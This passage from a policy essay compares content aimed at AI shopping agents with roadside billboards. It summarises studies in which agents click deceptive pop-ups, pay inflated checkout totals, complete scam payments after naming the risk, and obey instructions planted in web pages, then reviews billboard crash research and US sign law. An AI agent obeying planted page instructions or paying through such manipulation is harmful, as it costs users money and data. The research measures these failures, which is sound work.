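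How an agent reads the page also matters. Agents that received the page's elements along with a screenshot avoided at least 93 percent of pop-up advertisements. Agents with only a screenshot avoided 66 percent, and often failed because the cross that closes the pop-up was hard to see. The order was reversed for advertisements disguised as ordinary buttons, where agents with only a screenshot avoided 84 percent and the others between 45 and 69 percent. In some cases the software had passed the button to the model without the word "Advertisement" above it. A law that requires advertisers to label their content would do little to help an agent whose software separates the label from the advertisement.

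### Whether abler models resist better

Cuvin and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen-2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, and found that the share of traps that worked rose from 38.5 percent for the smallest to 73.7 percent for the largest. Increasing Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning budget from 256 to 16,384 tokens raised the share that worked on it from 37.6 to 71.2 percent. Extra reasoning made no difference for OpenAI's o3.

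One task was to buy the best air fryer in a shop where a pop-up urged visitors to get a certain fryer before it was gone. When allowed to reason only a little, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought a different fryer. When allowed to reason more, it also closed the pop-up, but later recalled the message as a possible sign of quality and bought the advertised fryer.

One explanation for part of the pattern is that a weak agent may not get far enough into a task to be caught. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7 percent of the tasks. Ersoy and colleagues tested six agents, all running on GPT-4o, across four mock websites with one deceptive element at a time. On average, the agents fell for it 41 percent of the time. BrowserUse completed 76 percent of tasks on pages without deceptive elements and fell for 69 percent of the traps, while WebArena completed 31 percent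 and fell for 15 percent. Recordings of weaker agents that had escaped a trap but failed the task showed agents getting stuck in loops or giving up early.

This is little comfort to people who use agents. An agent is only worth using if it reaches the checkout, so a low deception rate means little without the success rate.

### Pop-ups resisted, prices unchecked

Newer models have improved unevenly. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces*, Shi, Fang and Chen (2026) gave agents 45 shopping tasks in a mock store and added one of seven manipulations at a set point in each. They ran everything twice, once with a mild warning that websites may be untrustworthy and once with detailed safety rules.

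GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, never clicked an ordinary pop-up and clicked only 2 percent of those that another model had tailored to the user's task. But when the store inflated the checkout total by 20 percent, GPT-5.1 completed the purchase every time, even under the detailed rules, which required it to check that the total equalled the items plus shipping and tax. Larger overcharges, of 50 or 100 percent, made it stop more often.

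Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the same trouble with prices and much more with pop-ups. It clicked 62 percent of the ordinary pop-ups and all of the tailored ones. With the detailed rules, it still clicked 41 and 89 percent, respectively. None of the five models clicked ordinary banners, which sit on the page without blocking anything.

The overcharge has no counterpart at the roadside, because a billboard cannot change a driver's bill. It still shows that distraction is too narrow a test of harm, because the agent stayed on task and bought what the user wanted but paid the wrong price.

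The most recent of these experiments uses outright fraud. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam websites, including fake shops, rental listings and investment schemes, along with 53 legitimate sites for comparison. Every scam site showed a sign of fraud before the agent could pay or hand over data. The researchers had to add this sign to about half of them, because on many real scam sites the fraud becomes apparent only after payment.

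| Model | Completed the scam's request | Completed legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 100% |

Agents went through with 28 percent of the scams that asked for a payment but only 2 percent of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In 45 percent of successful scams, the agent had mentioned a specific risk beforehand. One agent questioned a $150 deposit to a private owner, which the site said would not count towards the rent, and then paid it. Agents that voiced a concern and paid anyway mostly gave the user's request as their reason, sometimes treating a spending limit as permission for any fee below it.

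When the researchers asked directly whether a site was a scam, the same models recognised 97 percent of the scams, including 95 percent of those that had earlier fooled them, so ignorance does not explain the failures well. Adding one sentence to the user's request, saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying, cut the scams' success rate by 24 percentage points in the three models tested, and the completion of legitimate tasks by 3 points. The agents needed a prompt to use what they knew, which suggests that agent makers and deployers are well placed to help, since they could easily add such a sentence.

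### What tips a choice between products

Honest persuasion is harder to measure because there is no wrong click to count. Researchers can only measure it by changing one feature of a page at random and seeing whether the agent's choices shift. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. The researchers shuffled the positions, varied prices and ratings, and assigned badges at random.

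To separate the effects of a product's position, badges, price, rating and number of reviews, Allouah and colleagues fitted a standard model of choice. Each product has a score *U*, which is the sum of these effects. The chance that the agent picks a product is *e* to the power *U*, divided by the sum of this quantity over all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, an "Overall Pick" badge added 1.06 to the score. This multiplies the odds of being picked by *e* to the power 1.06, or about 2.9, raising a 10 percent chance to 24 percent.

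| Change to a product with a 10% chance | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The agents thus discounted advertising slightly and trusted the shop's endorsement a great deal. The researchers estimated that a seller with the badge could charge 65 to 138 percent more, depending on the model, and sell just as often. Since the badges were assigned at random, they did not indicate quality, and the user would have paid more without getting a better product.

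Position mattered at least as much. With eight identical products, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the one in the bottom right corner 4.5 percent of the time and one in the middle of the top row about five times as often. GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column and Gemini the right-hand half. Telling the agents to ignore position barely reduced the effect, which remained even when they received a plain ranked list with no page layout.

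An advertiser who buys a top place therefore gains far more from the position than it loses from the "Sponsored" tag. Based on the published coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4, a tagged product in the second slot of the top row would still win about 24 percent of choices, compared with 4.5 percent for an untagged one in the bottom corner. The billboard comparison works best here, because the value lies in the location and the host controls it.

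Sellers can also reword product descriptions to appeal to buying agents. Allouah and colleagues had a second AI system rewrite one product's description this way, with instructions not to invent features. The change had no detectable effect in three quarters of cases, but in the rest the gains were large, up to 23.6 percentage points for a phone cover when Gemini was the buying agent. Nobody lied to the agent in these trials, and shopkeepers do nothing wrong when they improve descriptions for human readers. Still, such large gains from rewording alone suggest that the agent's preferences were shallow.

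The hotel experiment by Stöckl and Nitu has a weaker design for this purpose. Every version of their site carried advertisements, and the hotel on the banner also appeared in the ordinary listings, so a booking through the banner doesn't prove that the banner changed the choice. Their test of a sponsored listing for another hotel gives better evidence. When they added the word "Valentine's" to the listing's picture for two Valentine's Day requests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from booking that hotel in none of 20 runs to booking it in eight, and OpenAI's Operator agent went from none to twelve.

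The advertisement could also work without a click. After the researchers replaced the text banner with a picture, Claude often picked the advertised hotel from the ordinary listings instead of clicking the banner, and each time it cited details from the banner to justify its choice. A host that counts only clicks would have missed this influence, and so would a regulator who relied on the host's figures.

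### Do agents need more protection than people?

In the two experiments that tested both people and agents, people fell for about a third of the traps and agents for between a third and four fifths. The people tested were probably better than average at avoiding traps. Guo and colleagues' participants had a median age of 25, were well educated and shopped online every week, and earlier research that they cite found older and less educated consumers easier to manipulate. An agent that only matches these participants might therefore still avoid more traps than some of its users would. These experiments don't establish how current models compare with people. *ScamWorld* tested newer models than the other studies, but it had no human group and did not include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4.

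Average rates also don't show how mistakes spread. People vary, so a trick that works on one shopper may fail on another. But thousands of users may rely on the same model, and a layout that misleads it once will probably mislead it for most of them. The weakness can also change suddenly when the model is updated. Allouah and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference moved from the bottom row of the page to the top when Google replaced a preview of the model with the finished version. A placer who tests pages against a popular model can exploit such shared weaknesses in a way that no billboard company can with drivers.

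However, a company can correct a model in a way that nobody can correct the public. The one-sentence warning in *ScamWorld* shows how simple a correction can be, although earlier attempts were less effective. In Cuvin and colleagues' tests, definitions and examples of deceptive interfaces reduced the interfaces' effect by only 12 percent on average, and a second model that pointed out the traps reduced it by 29 percent.

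The case for giving agents special protection is strongest for covert deception, such as hidden fees and altered totals. People need protection from that too, so a rule written for people would already cover much of the problem. The case is weaker for plain distraction. In Shi and colleagues' tests, tailored pop-ups worked every time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and almost never on GPT-5.1, though the two models were released within two months of each other. A limit on such pop-ups would mainly have protected one company's customers from a weakness that a competitor had already fixed.

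## What driver-distraction research shows and how to apply it to agents

Experiments in mock shops show how often a page can lead an agent astray, but legislators also need to know how much harm follows. Traffic researchers have debated the same question about billboards since at least 1951. According to *Digital Advertising Billboards and Driver Distraction* (Sisiopiku, Stavrinos and colleagues, 2015), Minnesota's highway department reported in 1951 that intersections with four or more billboards had three times the crash rate of intersections with none. A year later, Michigan's highway department found that billboards had no effect on crash rates.

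The Minnesota figure does not by itself show that billboards cause crashes. Advertisers want their signs at busy intersections, which tend to be dangerous with or without advertising. This problem is called confounding. A third factor, here heavy traffic, leads to both billboards and crashes, so the two occur together even if neither causes the other. Most of the later disputes are about how to remove confounding.

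### From a glance to a crash

To prove that a sign causes crashes, a researcher has to show that drivers look at it, that they look long enough for it to matter, that their driving gets worse as a result, and that more crashes happen than would have without the sign. Proving one of these does not prove the next. A driver may look at signs only when the road ahead is empty, and most drivers who drift a little in their lane do not crash.

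Some of the best recent evidence for the first two links comes from Texas. *Assess Driver Distraction in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Pike, Shirinzad and colleagues, 2025) describes a project completed in November 2024, in which people in four cities drove a car whose cameras tracked their eyes. The researchers told them the study was about the car's monitoring system. Eighty-four people finished the drive, although Pike and colleagues report 85 in their project summary.

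Before any adjustment, drivers looked at about a quarter of the billboards in view, whether digital or standard. After the researchers adjusted for the city, the time of day, the sign's distance from the road and the clutter around it, the odds of a look were 31.6 percent higher for a digital billboard than for a standard one, which would raise a 26 percent chance to about 32 percent. In their model, the researchers compared each type of billboard with the state's own electronic message signs and did not test digital against standard billboards directly, so chance may explain some of the gap.

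The evidence that drivers look longer at digital billboards is firmer. When drivers looked at a digital billboard, they spent more than two seconds on it 12 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a standard one. A difference this large in viewing times would rarely arise by chance. But the numbers are small. Drivers took 21 long looks at digital billboards and seven at standard ones, or roughly 3 and 1 percent of the occasions when they could have looked.

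Two seconds matters because earlier research, cited by Sisiopiku and colleagues, found that looking away from the road for longer than that accounts for 23 percent of crashes and near-crashes in metropolitan areas. That figure covers every reason for looking away, including phones and passengers. Pike and colleagues also recorded one total time for each driver and sign, which may combine several short glances, so the 12 percent is not directly comparable.

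Drivers seem to ration their attention to some extent. The odds that they looked at a sign were 45 percent lower in fairly cluttered surroundings than in the simplest ones. If drivers look mainly when they have attention to spare, long looks are less dangerous than their length suggests.

Most evidence on the third link comes from driving simulators, which let researchers control the conditions, but drivers in them know that nobody can get hurt. In an Australian experiment reviewed by Sisiopiku and colleagues, billboards delayed the responses of 48 drivers to road signs by half a second to a second, and static billboards caused about as much delay as changing ones. On real streets in Toronto, according to the review by Pike and colleagues, drivers braked without good cause 19 percent of the time near video signs and 12 percent near ordinary ones. Mollu, Pirdavani and Brijs (2018) acknowledge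 in *Driving simulator study on the influence of digital illuminated billboards* that a direct causal link between billboard distraction and crashes is "difficult to prove".

### Counting crashes

Pike and colleagues also looked for that link at 220 digital billboards in Texas. They counted crashes on the stretch of road from which drivers could see each billboard, for three years before it went up and for up to three years afterwards. For comparison, they used an equal stretch on the opposite side of the highway, where traffic and weather would have changed in much the same way.

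The method estimates how many crashes would have happened without the signs. On the comparison side, crashes fell from 5,040 before to 4,996 after. If crashes on the billboard side had fallen in the same proportion, they would have gone from 5,285 to 5,239. The actual number was 5,103. The researchers estimated the ratio of actual to expected crashes at 0.98, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.89 to 1.06. For crashes that police attributed to distraction, the ratio was 1.05, with an interval from 0.88 to 1.21.

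The study found no statistically significant effect, but it could not rule out a 6 percent rise in all crashes or a 21 percent rise in distraction crashes. Two features of the design may also have hidden an effect. The researchers had to infer many installation dates from Google's street photographs, so some crashes may have been counted in the wrong period, before or after installation. Where a sign had two faces, drivers on the comparison side had just passed the other face. If distraction lingers, it would have caused crashes on both sides, and the comparison would have missed most of the effect.

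Sisiopiku and colleagues studied far fewer signs and reached a different result. They compared the stretch of road where drivers approached a digital billboard with a stretch beyond it, at eight sites in Alabama and ten in Florida.

| | Crashes near the sign | Crashes beyond it | Rate near the sign | Rate beyond it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alabama | 49 | 28 | 0.221 | 0.156 |
| Florida | 215 | 162 | 0.809 | 0.608 |

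The rates are crashes per million vehicle miles. The researchers say the rates are 29 and 25 percent higher near the signs, but those figures are the decreases from the first zone to the second. The increases from the second zone to the first are 42 and 33 percent.

Neither result is robust. In Florida, seven of the ten sites had a higher crash rate beyond the sign, and the overall difference depends on one stretch of Interstate 95 in Miami, with 97 crashes near the sign and 35 beyond it. Without that site, there were 118 crashes near the signs and 127 beyond them, and the crash rate was higher beyond the signs. In Alabama, half the sites had a higher crash rate near the sign. The statistical test there compared numbers of crashes, although the zones near the signs were longer in total, and its result would not be significant at the usual 5 percent level in a standard two-sided test. If the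 Alabama crashes were independent, the true ratio of the crash rate near the signs to the rate beyond them could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.9 to 2.3.

Location is also a problem because many of the Florida billboards stood shortly after an interchange, and the approach to them was where cars had just joined the highway. Sisiopiku and colleagues chose zones with similar layouts to limit this effect, but they could not eliminate it because the billboards' locations were fixed.

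Oviedo-Trespalacios, Truelove and colleagues (2019) reviewed 90 documents in *The impact of road advertising signs on driver behaviour* and concluded that the evidence does not establish a direct relationship between changes in driving and crashes. They saw an emerging trend towards higher crash risk, mainly for signs that change often, but found serious methodological limitations in most of the studies. The later Texas result does little to resolve this uncertainty.

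### The death toll on the message board

The most convincing evidence that a roadside sign can cause crashes comes from a safety campaign in Texas. Since August 2012, the state has used electronic message boards over its highways to tell drivers how many people have died on its roads that year, mainly during the week before the state transportation commission's monthly meeting. Hall and Madsen (2020) used this schedule as a natural experiment in *Can behavioral interventions be too salient*.

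The researchers compared the same stretch of road at the same hour and weekday across different weeks of a month. For example, they could compare crashes between two and three on a Thursday afternoon in the campaign week with crashes at that hour on the month's other Thursdays. This removes most confounding, because the road, the sign and the usual traffic stay the same while the message changes. The data covered 886 message boards and tens of millions of hourly observations.

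In campaign weeks, there were 1.36 percent more crashes on the ten kilometres of road after a board. This understates the effect of the message because many boards displayed something else for part of the week. Hall and Madsen estimated that actually displaying the death toll raised crashes by 4.5 to 7.9 percent. The University of Toronto's *Highway death toll signs associated with more crashes, researchers find*, which covers the version published in *Science* in 2022, gives the figure as 4.5 percent.

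Hall and Madsen found no meaningful rise in crashes on roads leading up to the boards, where drivers had not yet read the message, or in the same weeks before the campaign began, so the week before the meeting does not seem to be more dangerous in itself. The pattern of crashes also fits distraction. Collisions between vehicles increased while single-vehicle crashes did not, and the effect was greater on complicated stretches of road and when the boards showed a higher death toll. The effect did not fade over five years, so drivers were not getting used to the message.

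These findings apply only loosely to advertising. The boards hang over the road, and a death toll is more disturbing than most advertisements. Hall and Madsen also compared messages on the same board, so their study isolates the effect of content and does not show whether the board itself distracts drivers. Limiting the size or position of signs would not have removed the harm they measured.

Their estimate does explain why the Texas billboard study could find no effect, since a 4.5 percent rise lies within that study's margin of error. A rough calculation that treats crashes as independent suggests that a study of that design would need about 16,000 crashes in each of its four groups (before and after, on each side of the road) to have an 80 percent chance of detecting such a rise, but the Texas study had about 5,000.

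### Who paid, and the industry's reply

| Study | Signs | Who paid | Result for crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albuquerque, 2010 | 17 digital billboards | The billboard industry's research foundation | No significant relationship |
| Richmond, Virginia, area, 2010 | 14 digital billboards | The same foundation | No significant relationship |
| Sisiopiku and colleagues | 18 digital billboards | Federal and state transport departments | Higher overall near the signs, but mixed by site |
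| Pike and colleagues | 220 digital billboards | Texas and federal road agencies | No significant change |
| Hall and Madsen | 886 official message boards | Canadian and EU public research funds | About 4.5 percent more after a death-toll message |

Sisiopiku and colleagues, whose review describes the Albuquerque and Richmond studies, warn readers to pay attention to funding. But funding does not fully explain the null results, because the Texas study also had one, and the two road agencies that paid for it have no stake in selling advertising. Small samples and weak comparisons can lead a study to find an effect or miss one, whoever funds it.

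*Digital Traffic Safety*, from the industry's trade body, the Outdoor Advertising Association of America (OAAA), maintains that digital billboards are not related to crashes, citing both the industry's own studies and statements from state and local officials. It also says that typical glances last less than a second and that the longest fixation on a digital billboard in a federal study of drivers in two cities was 1.34 seconds, well below the danger threshold.

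The industry has the stronger case on crashes, in that nobody has reliably tied them to ordinary billboards. Its argument about glances is weaker. A fixation is a rest of the eyes on one point, and a glance can contain several, so the longest glance can last longer than the longest fixation. OAAA also concedes that drivers in the federal study were more likely to look at digital billboards than at standard ones, and that drivers in the industry's own Cleveland test looked at digital ones for longer. The two sides therefore agree more about the first two links than their slogans suggest.

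### Regulating without proof of crashes

Regulators have often acted on evidence of distraction alone. Federal guidance from 2007, which Sisiopiku and colleagues summarise, recommends that a digital billboard hold each message for eight seconds and change it within one or two seconds. *Study*, a Streetsblog USA news article on the death-toll research, reports that Sweden has made digital billboards illegal. New Zealand's road agency submitted the simulator study by Mollu and colleagues as evidence to a district council, although the study says that crashes are hard to link to signs. Pike and colleagues found no significant effect on crashes but still recommended that officials consider distraction when deciding where to allow signs.

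There is a good case for limiting roadside signs before crash data show harm. Crashes near any one sign are so rare that a real but modest effect can go undetected for years, while other road users bear a risk they did not choose. The early steps from sign to crash are fairly well established, and a limit on brightness or on how fast messages change costs an advertiser little. A legislature can also relax the limit later if the danger turns out not to exist.

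One objection is that a rule based on distraction alone has no obvious stopping point. In the Texas test, drivers looked at 55 percent of the state's own message boards, about twice the share for billboards, and nobody proposes to ban those boards. Drivers' behaviour in cluttered surroundings also suggests that they may compensate for distraction. A restriction can therefore burden businesses and speakers without preventing any crashes. Officials' intuitions about safety are a poor substitute for measurement. For example, at least 27 states adopted death-toll messages because they believed the messages would save lives.

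The argument for acting early seems stronger for limits that are reversible and place little burden on speakers. A ban needs more justification, because it burdens speakers more and an unproven benefit has to justify all of that burden. In both cases, a regulator that acts early should plan to check later whether it was right. Hall similarly said that road agencies should test their messages to learn which ones distract and which ones help.

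### The same chain for agents

Content aimed at AI agents also has to go through four steps before it does harm. It must reach the model (exposure) and influence what the agent is trying to do or how it weighs its options (capture). The agent must then do something its user did not want (wrong action), and someone must end up worse off (loss).

| Link | Driver | Agent | Evidence for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
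| Exposure | Looks at the sign | Receives the content | Counts of archived pages, little on what agents actually open |
| Capture | Keeps looking | Changes its plan or its weighing of options | Some, from models' internal activity and written reasoning |
| Wrong action | Brakes late or drifts | Clicks, pays or sends something | Many laboratory experiments |
| Loss | Crashes | Costs someone money, data or time | Hardly any outside the laboratory |

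Attention is harder to measure in agents than in drivers, but wrong actions are easier to identify. Eye trackers measure a driver's attention well, while the nearest equivalent for agents is a classifier like the one Ye and colleagues used to detect which speaker a model attributes a text to. Researchers can observe an agent's wrong action directly because the agent either buys the insurance or declines it, whereas a driver's slight loss of control is a matter of degree.

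The last link is missing in both fields, for different reasons. Road crashes are well recorded but hard to attribute to a sign. Texas requires a report of any crash that injures someone or does more than $1,000 of apparent damage, so Hall and Madsen could count the crashes. On the web, it is hard to learn that anything went wrong, because a traveller whose agent overpaid by €30 may never notice and has no duty to report it.

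The chain fits some kinds of content better than others. An inflated checkout total causes harm when the agent fails to notice it, even if nothing has captured the agent's attention. In the scam tests by Wu and colleagues, many agents named a specific risk and paid anyway, so evidence that an agent noticed a warning is weak evidence that the agent was safe.

### Eight pages in a million

With a number for each link, anyone can estimate the harm. If *R* is the number of pages that agents read, *e* the share of pages with a planted instruction, *c* the compliance rate and *d* the average loss when an agent obeys, then

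expected loss = *R* × *e* × *c* × *d*.

The counts from the public web supply two of these. Khodayari and colleagues found planted instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages in the Common Crawl archive, or about eight in a million. Their overall total of 11,722 pages includes the results of targeted searches elsewhere, so it cannot be used to calculate a rate. Agents reading a billion random pages from the archive would encounter about 8,060 with planted instructions. At the compliance rates in the researchers' tests, 0.2 to 8 percent, the agents would obey the instructions on between 16 and 645 of those pages.

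The formula has no single correct value of *c*, because even this wide range depends on the test. In *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules* (2026), a small open model obeyed 25 percent of the instructions that researchers placed in retrieved text. At that rate, the billion page reads would produce about 2,000 obeyed instructions.

The larger problem is *e*. Agents do not open pages at random, and a placer can make them more likely to open a planted page, as the fraudsters in Zscaler's cases did by packing their pages with search terms. If such efforts led agents to a planted page once in every thousand reads, a billion reads would include a million encounters, and the same compliance rates would give between 2,000 and 80,000 obeyed instructions. Someone would have to examine the browsing logs of working agents to learn whether one in a thousand is too high or too low, since an archive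 of the web cannot show this.

There is also an error in the other direction, because most planted instructions would do a user little harm even if an agent obeyed them. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 instructions, of which only 13 were attempts to steal data. If the same proportion held among the 8,060 encounters, about seven would involve attempted theft, and at 8 percent compliance the agents would probably obey at most one.

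Multiplying averages is also accurate only if the factors are unrelated, which is doubtful. A thief has more reason than a prankster to bring agents to the page, test the wording on popular models and ask for something valuable, so exposure, compliance and loss are likely to be high together. Applying the formula to each type of content separately and adding the results works better, because an average over all types can obscure the few that cause most of the loss.

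Ordinary commercial content belongs in that sum and may well add more to it than the injections do. If agents made a million hotel bookings, one in a hundred included a €20 extra ticked in advance, and agents left half of those extras in place, users would lose €100,000. One half is at the low end of what Cuvin and colleagues and Guo and colleagues measured. The frequency and price are invented but plausible, and the example involves no hidden text or criminals.

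### The same trip, with and without the sign

Hall and Madsen needed an unusual schedule in Texas to make a fair comparison, because nobody can send the same driver down the same road at the same moment both with and without the billboard. Researchers can come very close to doing this with an agent.

To test the spa offer on the booking site, a researcher would save two copies of the site and remove the offer from one. The researcher would then give the same agent the same request for a Paris room under €150 many times on each copy, in random order, and compare the rooms booked and the prices paid. If 2 percent of bookings exceeded the limit without the offer and 6 percent with it, about 370 runs on each copy would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Because the copies differ only in the offer, the result can't be confounded by outside conditions, such as traffic and weather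 in a roadside study.

A third copy could carry a neutral paragraph of the same length in the same place. This serves the same purpose as Hall and Madsen's checks on untreated roads. If the neutral paragraph does as much damage as the offer, the problem is clutter, not the advertiser's message. The distinction matters to a regulator because limiting the amount of content requires a different kind of rule from restricting its message.

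Such trials remove one of the better reasons for regulating on suspicion, which is that proof takes too long. A highway department may wait decades for proof that a sign causes crashes, but an agent maker or a consumer agency could test a suspect page design within days. It would be reasonable to expect that evidence before anyone restricts a particular kind of content, at least when the alleged harm is a wrong action that a test can reproduce.

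However, running one model a thousand times is like observing a thousand trips by one driver. The results are precise for that model but of little use for predicting how another will behave, as the gap between GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on pop-ups showed. Researchers who test 84 drivers can hope that other drivers are similar, and drivers change slowly. With agents, researchers need to repeat the tests whenever a company updates its model.

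Test conditions can also change behaviour. Pike and colleagues describe an experiment in which Luoma compared 77 drivers who knew they were in a study with 311 who did not. The unaware drivers went faster. A model may likewise act differently in an online shop that looks artificial, which is a reason to test with copies of real pages rather than simplified ones.

Repeated trials measure capture and wrong action, but their main limitation is that they don't measure how often agents encounter the content or what their users lose. A booking site could partly fill that gap by copying the Texas timetable. It could show agents its sponsored listings for three weeks of each month, withhold them in the fourth, and compare cancellations, refunds and complaints. The site and the agents' deployers already hold most of the records needed, but they have little reason to publish the results unless someone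 with legal authority requires it.

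## How the law regulates roadside signs

American lawmakers began regulating roadside advertising long before anyone could measure its effect on drivers. The U.S. Supreme Court recounts in *City of Austin, Texas v. Reagan National Advertising of Austin, LLC* (2022) that, by some accounts, they started in the late 1860s, after sellers of patent medicines had put conspicuous advertisements on rocks and barns. Modern sign laws are meant to prevent ugliness as well as danger, which is one reason lawmakers have never had to wait for crash data before passing them. Most of these laws limit only a sign's location, size and brightness, not its wording. Traffic codes are much stricter about signs that give drivers false orders.

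### The Highway Beautification Act

Congress passed the main federal law, the Highway Beautification Act, in 1965. The act requires each state to control advertising along interstates and other major highways, and a state that fails to do so loses 10 percent of its federal highway money. The act does not itself ban billboards. Its stated purposes, in the U.S. Code's *Control of outdoor advertising*, are to protect the public's investment in highways, to promote the safety and recreational value of travel, and to preserve natural beauty.

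The act treats signs differently depending on what they advertise. A restaurant may put up a sign for itself on its own land, and an owner may advertise the land for sale. The act mostly confines off-premises signs, which advertise something elsewhere, to commercial and industrial areas. Signs there must meet limits on size, lighting and spacing that each state agreed on with the federal government, usually in the late 1960s or early 1970s. About two thirds of the states and tens of thousands of towns and cities now distinguish between on-premises and off-premises signs.

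At first the act covered only signs within 660 feet of the highway's edge. Advertisers responded with "jumbo" signs large enough to read from beyond that line, as *A History and Overview of the Federal Outdoor Advertising Control Program* notes. Congress then extended the act to more distant signs outside urban areas if their owners had put them up for people on the highway to read. This purpose test is harder to evade than a fixed distance, but it is also harder to enforce because it leads to arguments about what the owner intended.

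### Permits, size, light and removal

States usually enforce these limits through permits. They also keep inventories of signs and patrol the highways for illegal ones. Cities also run permit systems. In Salina, Kansas, anyone who wants to paint or build a sign must first apply to the zoning administrator, as Judge Matheson (2026) explains in *Cozy Inn, Incorporated v. City of Salina, Kansas*. The administrator must decide within ten days, unless the applicant agrees to wait longer, and must refuse if the sign would exceed the area the property may use for signs. The deadline protects applicants because, without it, officials could block a sign indefinitely without giving a reason.

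Digital billboards required new rules because the old federal-state agreements prohibited flashing, intermittent and moving lights. In its 2007 guidance, the Federal Highway Administration decided that an electronic sign does not count as moving if each message stays still for a reasonable time. The agency recommended eight seconds per message, based on the minimums states had already adopted, which were usually between 4 and 10 seconds. It cited no experiment. It also listed other standards that states had found useful: signs should dim as daylight fades, freeze if they malfunction, and show no animation or video. Digital signs must stand at least as far apart as the state's agreement requires for other signs, and farther if necessary for safety.

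Austin, Texas, went further and prohibited all new off-premises signs. Owners could keep their existing signs and change the messages, but they could not make the signs brighter or convert them to digital displays. At the Supreme Court, the city acknowledged that it wanted to phase the signs out. Judge Southwick (2023), in *Reagan National Advertising of Austin, Incorporated v. City of Austin*, suggests that owners who cannot convert may eventually give up their signs, because digital signs probably earn more.

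A gradual approach can also save a city money. The Iowa Legislature's *Compensation for sign removal* requires a town that takes down a lawful off-premises sign to pay both the sign's owner and the landowner in cash. The federal act similarly requires compensation for signs that must come down under it, and the federal government pays 75 percent of the cost.

Owners of unlawful signs don't get this treatment. In *Multimedia Technologies, Inc. v. City of Atlanta, Georgia*, Judge Pryor (2026) describes how Atlanta gave a company 30 days to remove two signs beside Interstate 85. When the signs stayed up, the city pursued both the company that placed them and the landowner that hosted them, twice issuing arrest citations to the company's president and a representative of the landowner.

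### Signs that give false orders

State traffic codes also forbid private signs that look like official ones. Arizona's *Display of unauthorized signs, signals or markings* prohibits any unauthorized sign in view of a highway that imitates or resembles an official traffic sign, hides one, or "attempts to direct the movement of traffic." The highway authority may remove such a sign without notice. Ohio's *Unauthorized sign or signal resembling a traffic control device* is nearly the same and makes a violation a minor misdemeanor, or a more serious one if the offender has a traffic conviction from the past year. California's version of the ban, *Vehicle Code section 21465*, has not changed since 1967.

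Under these laws, a resemblance is enough to make a sign illegal. Nobody has to show that the sign caused a crash, that it fooled a driver or that its owner meant any harm.

Arizona and Ohio make an exception for signs on private land beside the highway that give useful directions, as long as nobody could mistake them for official signs. For example, a farmer may put up a sign telling drivers to turn left for peaches, but it may not be a red octagon like a stop sign.

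There are good reasons to treat a false order more harshly than an advertisement, though the statutes don't state them. An advertisement can distract a driver, but she can ignore it, and any danger is a side effect of a lawful business. A fake stop sign works because drivers have a legal duty to obey real ones, so paying attention doesn't protect them, and the most careful drivers are the most likely to stop. Drivers who have seen a few fakes also have reason to doubt real signs elsewhere. The public loses little when a fake sign is removed, because its owner can still advertise or argue in some other form.

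Arizona and Ohio also protect the authority of official signs by banning commercial advertising on highway traffic signs, even if a public authority wants the income.

The ban on false orders is the closest match in sign law to the hotel page's hidden instruction, but its wording is broad. A protester's placard urging drivers to turn back before a bridge also attempts to direct traffic, and an official has to read the placard to know that. The Supreme Court did not settle until 2022 whether a sign law restricts speech because of its content merely because officials must read a sign to apply the law.

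### Free-speech tests: Metromedia and Reed

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and it binds states and cities as well as Congress. When someone challenges a sign law, the result often depends on which of two tests the court applies.

| | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Typical rules | Content-neutral rules, and rules that cover only commercial speech | Rules that single out a topic or message |
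| Goal the government must have | Significant | Compelling |
| Fit between rule and goal | The rule need not be the least restrictive one available | The rule must restrict as little speech as possible |
| Usual result for sign laws | Often stands | Almost always falls |

In *Metromedia v. San Diego* (1981), billboard companies challenged a city ordinance that banned off-premises commercial billboards and most noncommercial ones. The Supreme Court upheld the commercial ban under intermediate scrutiny. It accepted the long-standing judgement of local lawmakers and other courts that billboards endanger traffic, and did not require San Diego to prove it.

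The companies objected that the ordinance allowed an identical, equally distracting sign if it advertised something sold on the same property. The Court conceded the "apparent incongruity" but upheld the distinction. A city could reasonably think that off-premises advertising, which changes from time to time, was the worse problem. It could also decide that a business has a stronger interest in telling people where it is than in renting out its wall for other advertising.

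San Diego lost on noncommercial signs because it had allowed some subjects and banned others. Four justices, one short of a majority, reasoned that a city may favor some kinds of advertising over others but may not choose the subjects of public debate. They also objected that the ordinance treated commercial messages more favorably than noncommercial ones, although the Constitution gives noncommercial speech more protection.

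*Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) concerned an Arizona town that sorted signs into 23 categories, each with its own limits on size, place and time. Signs expressing ideas received the best treatment, followed by election signs. Temporary signs directing people to events such as church services had the strictest limits. They could go up no earlier than 12 hours before the event and had to come down within an hour after it. The Supreme Court held that a law is content-based if it applies to speech because of its topic, idea or message. Gilbert's code was content-based by that definition and failed strict scrutiny. The town's motive did not matter, because a later official who was hostile to churches could use the same rules to keep people from finding a service.

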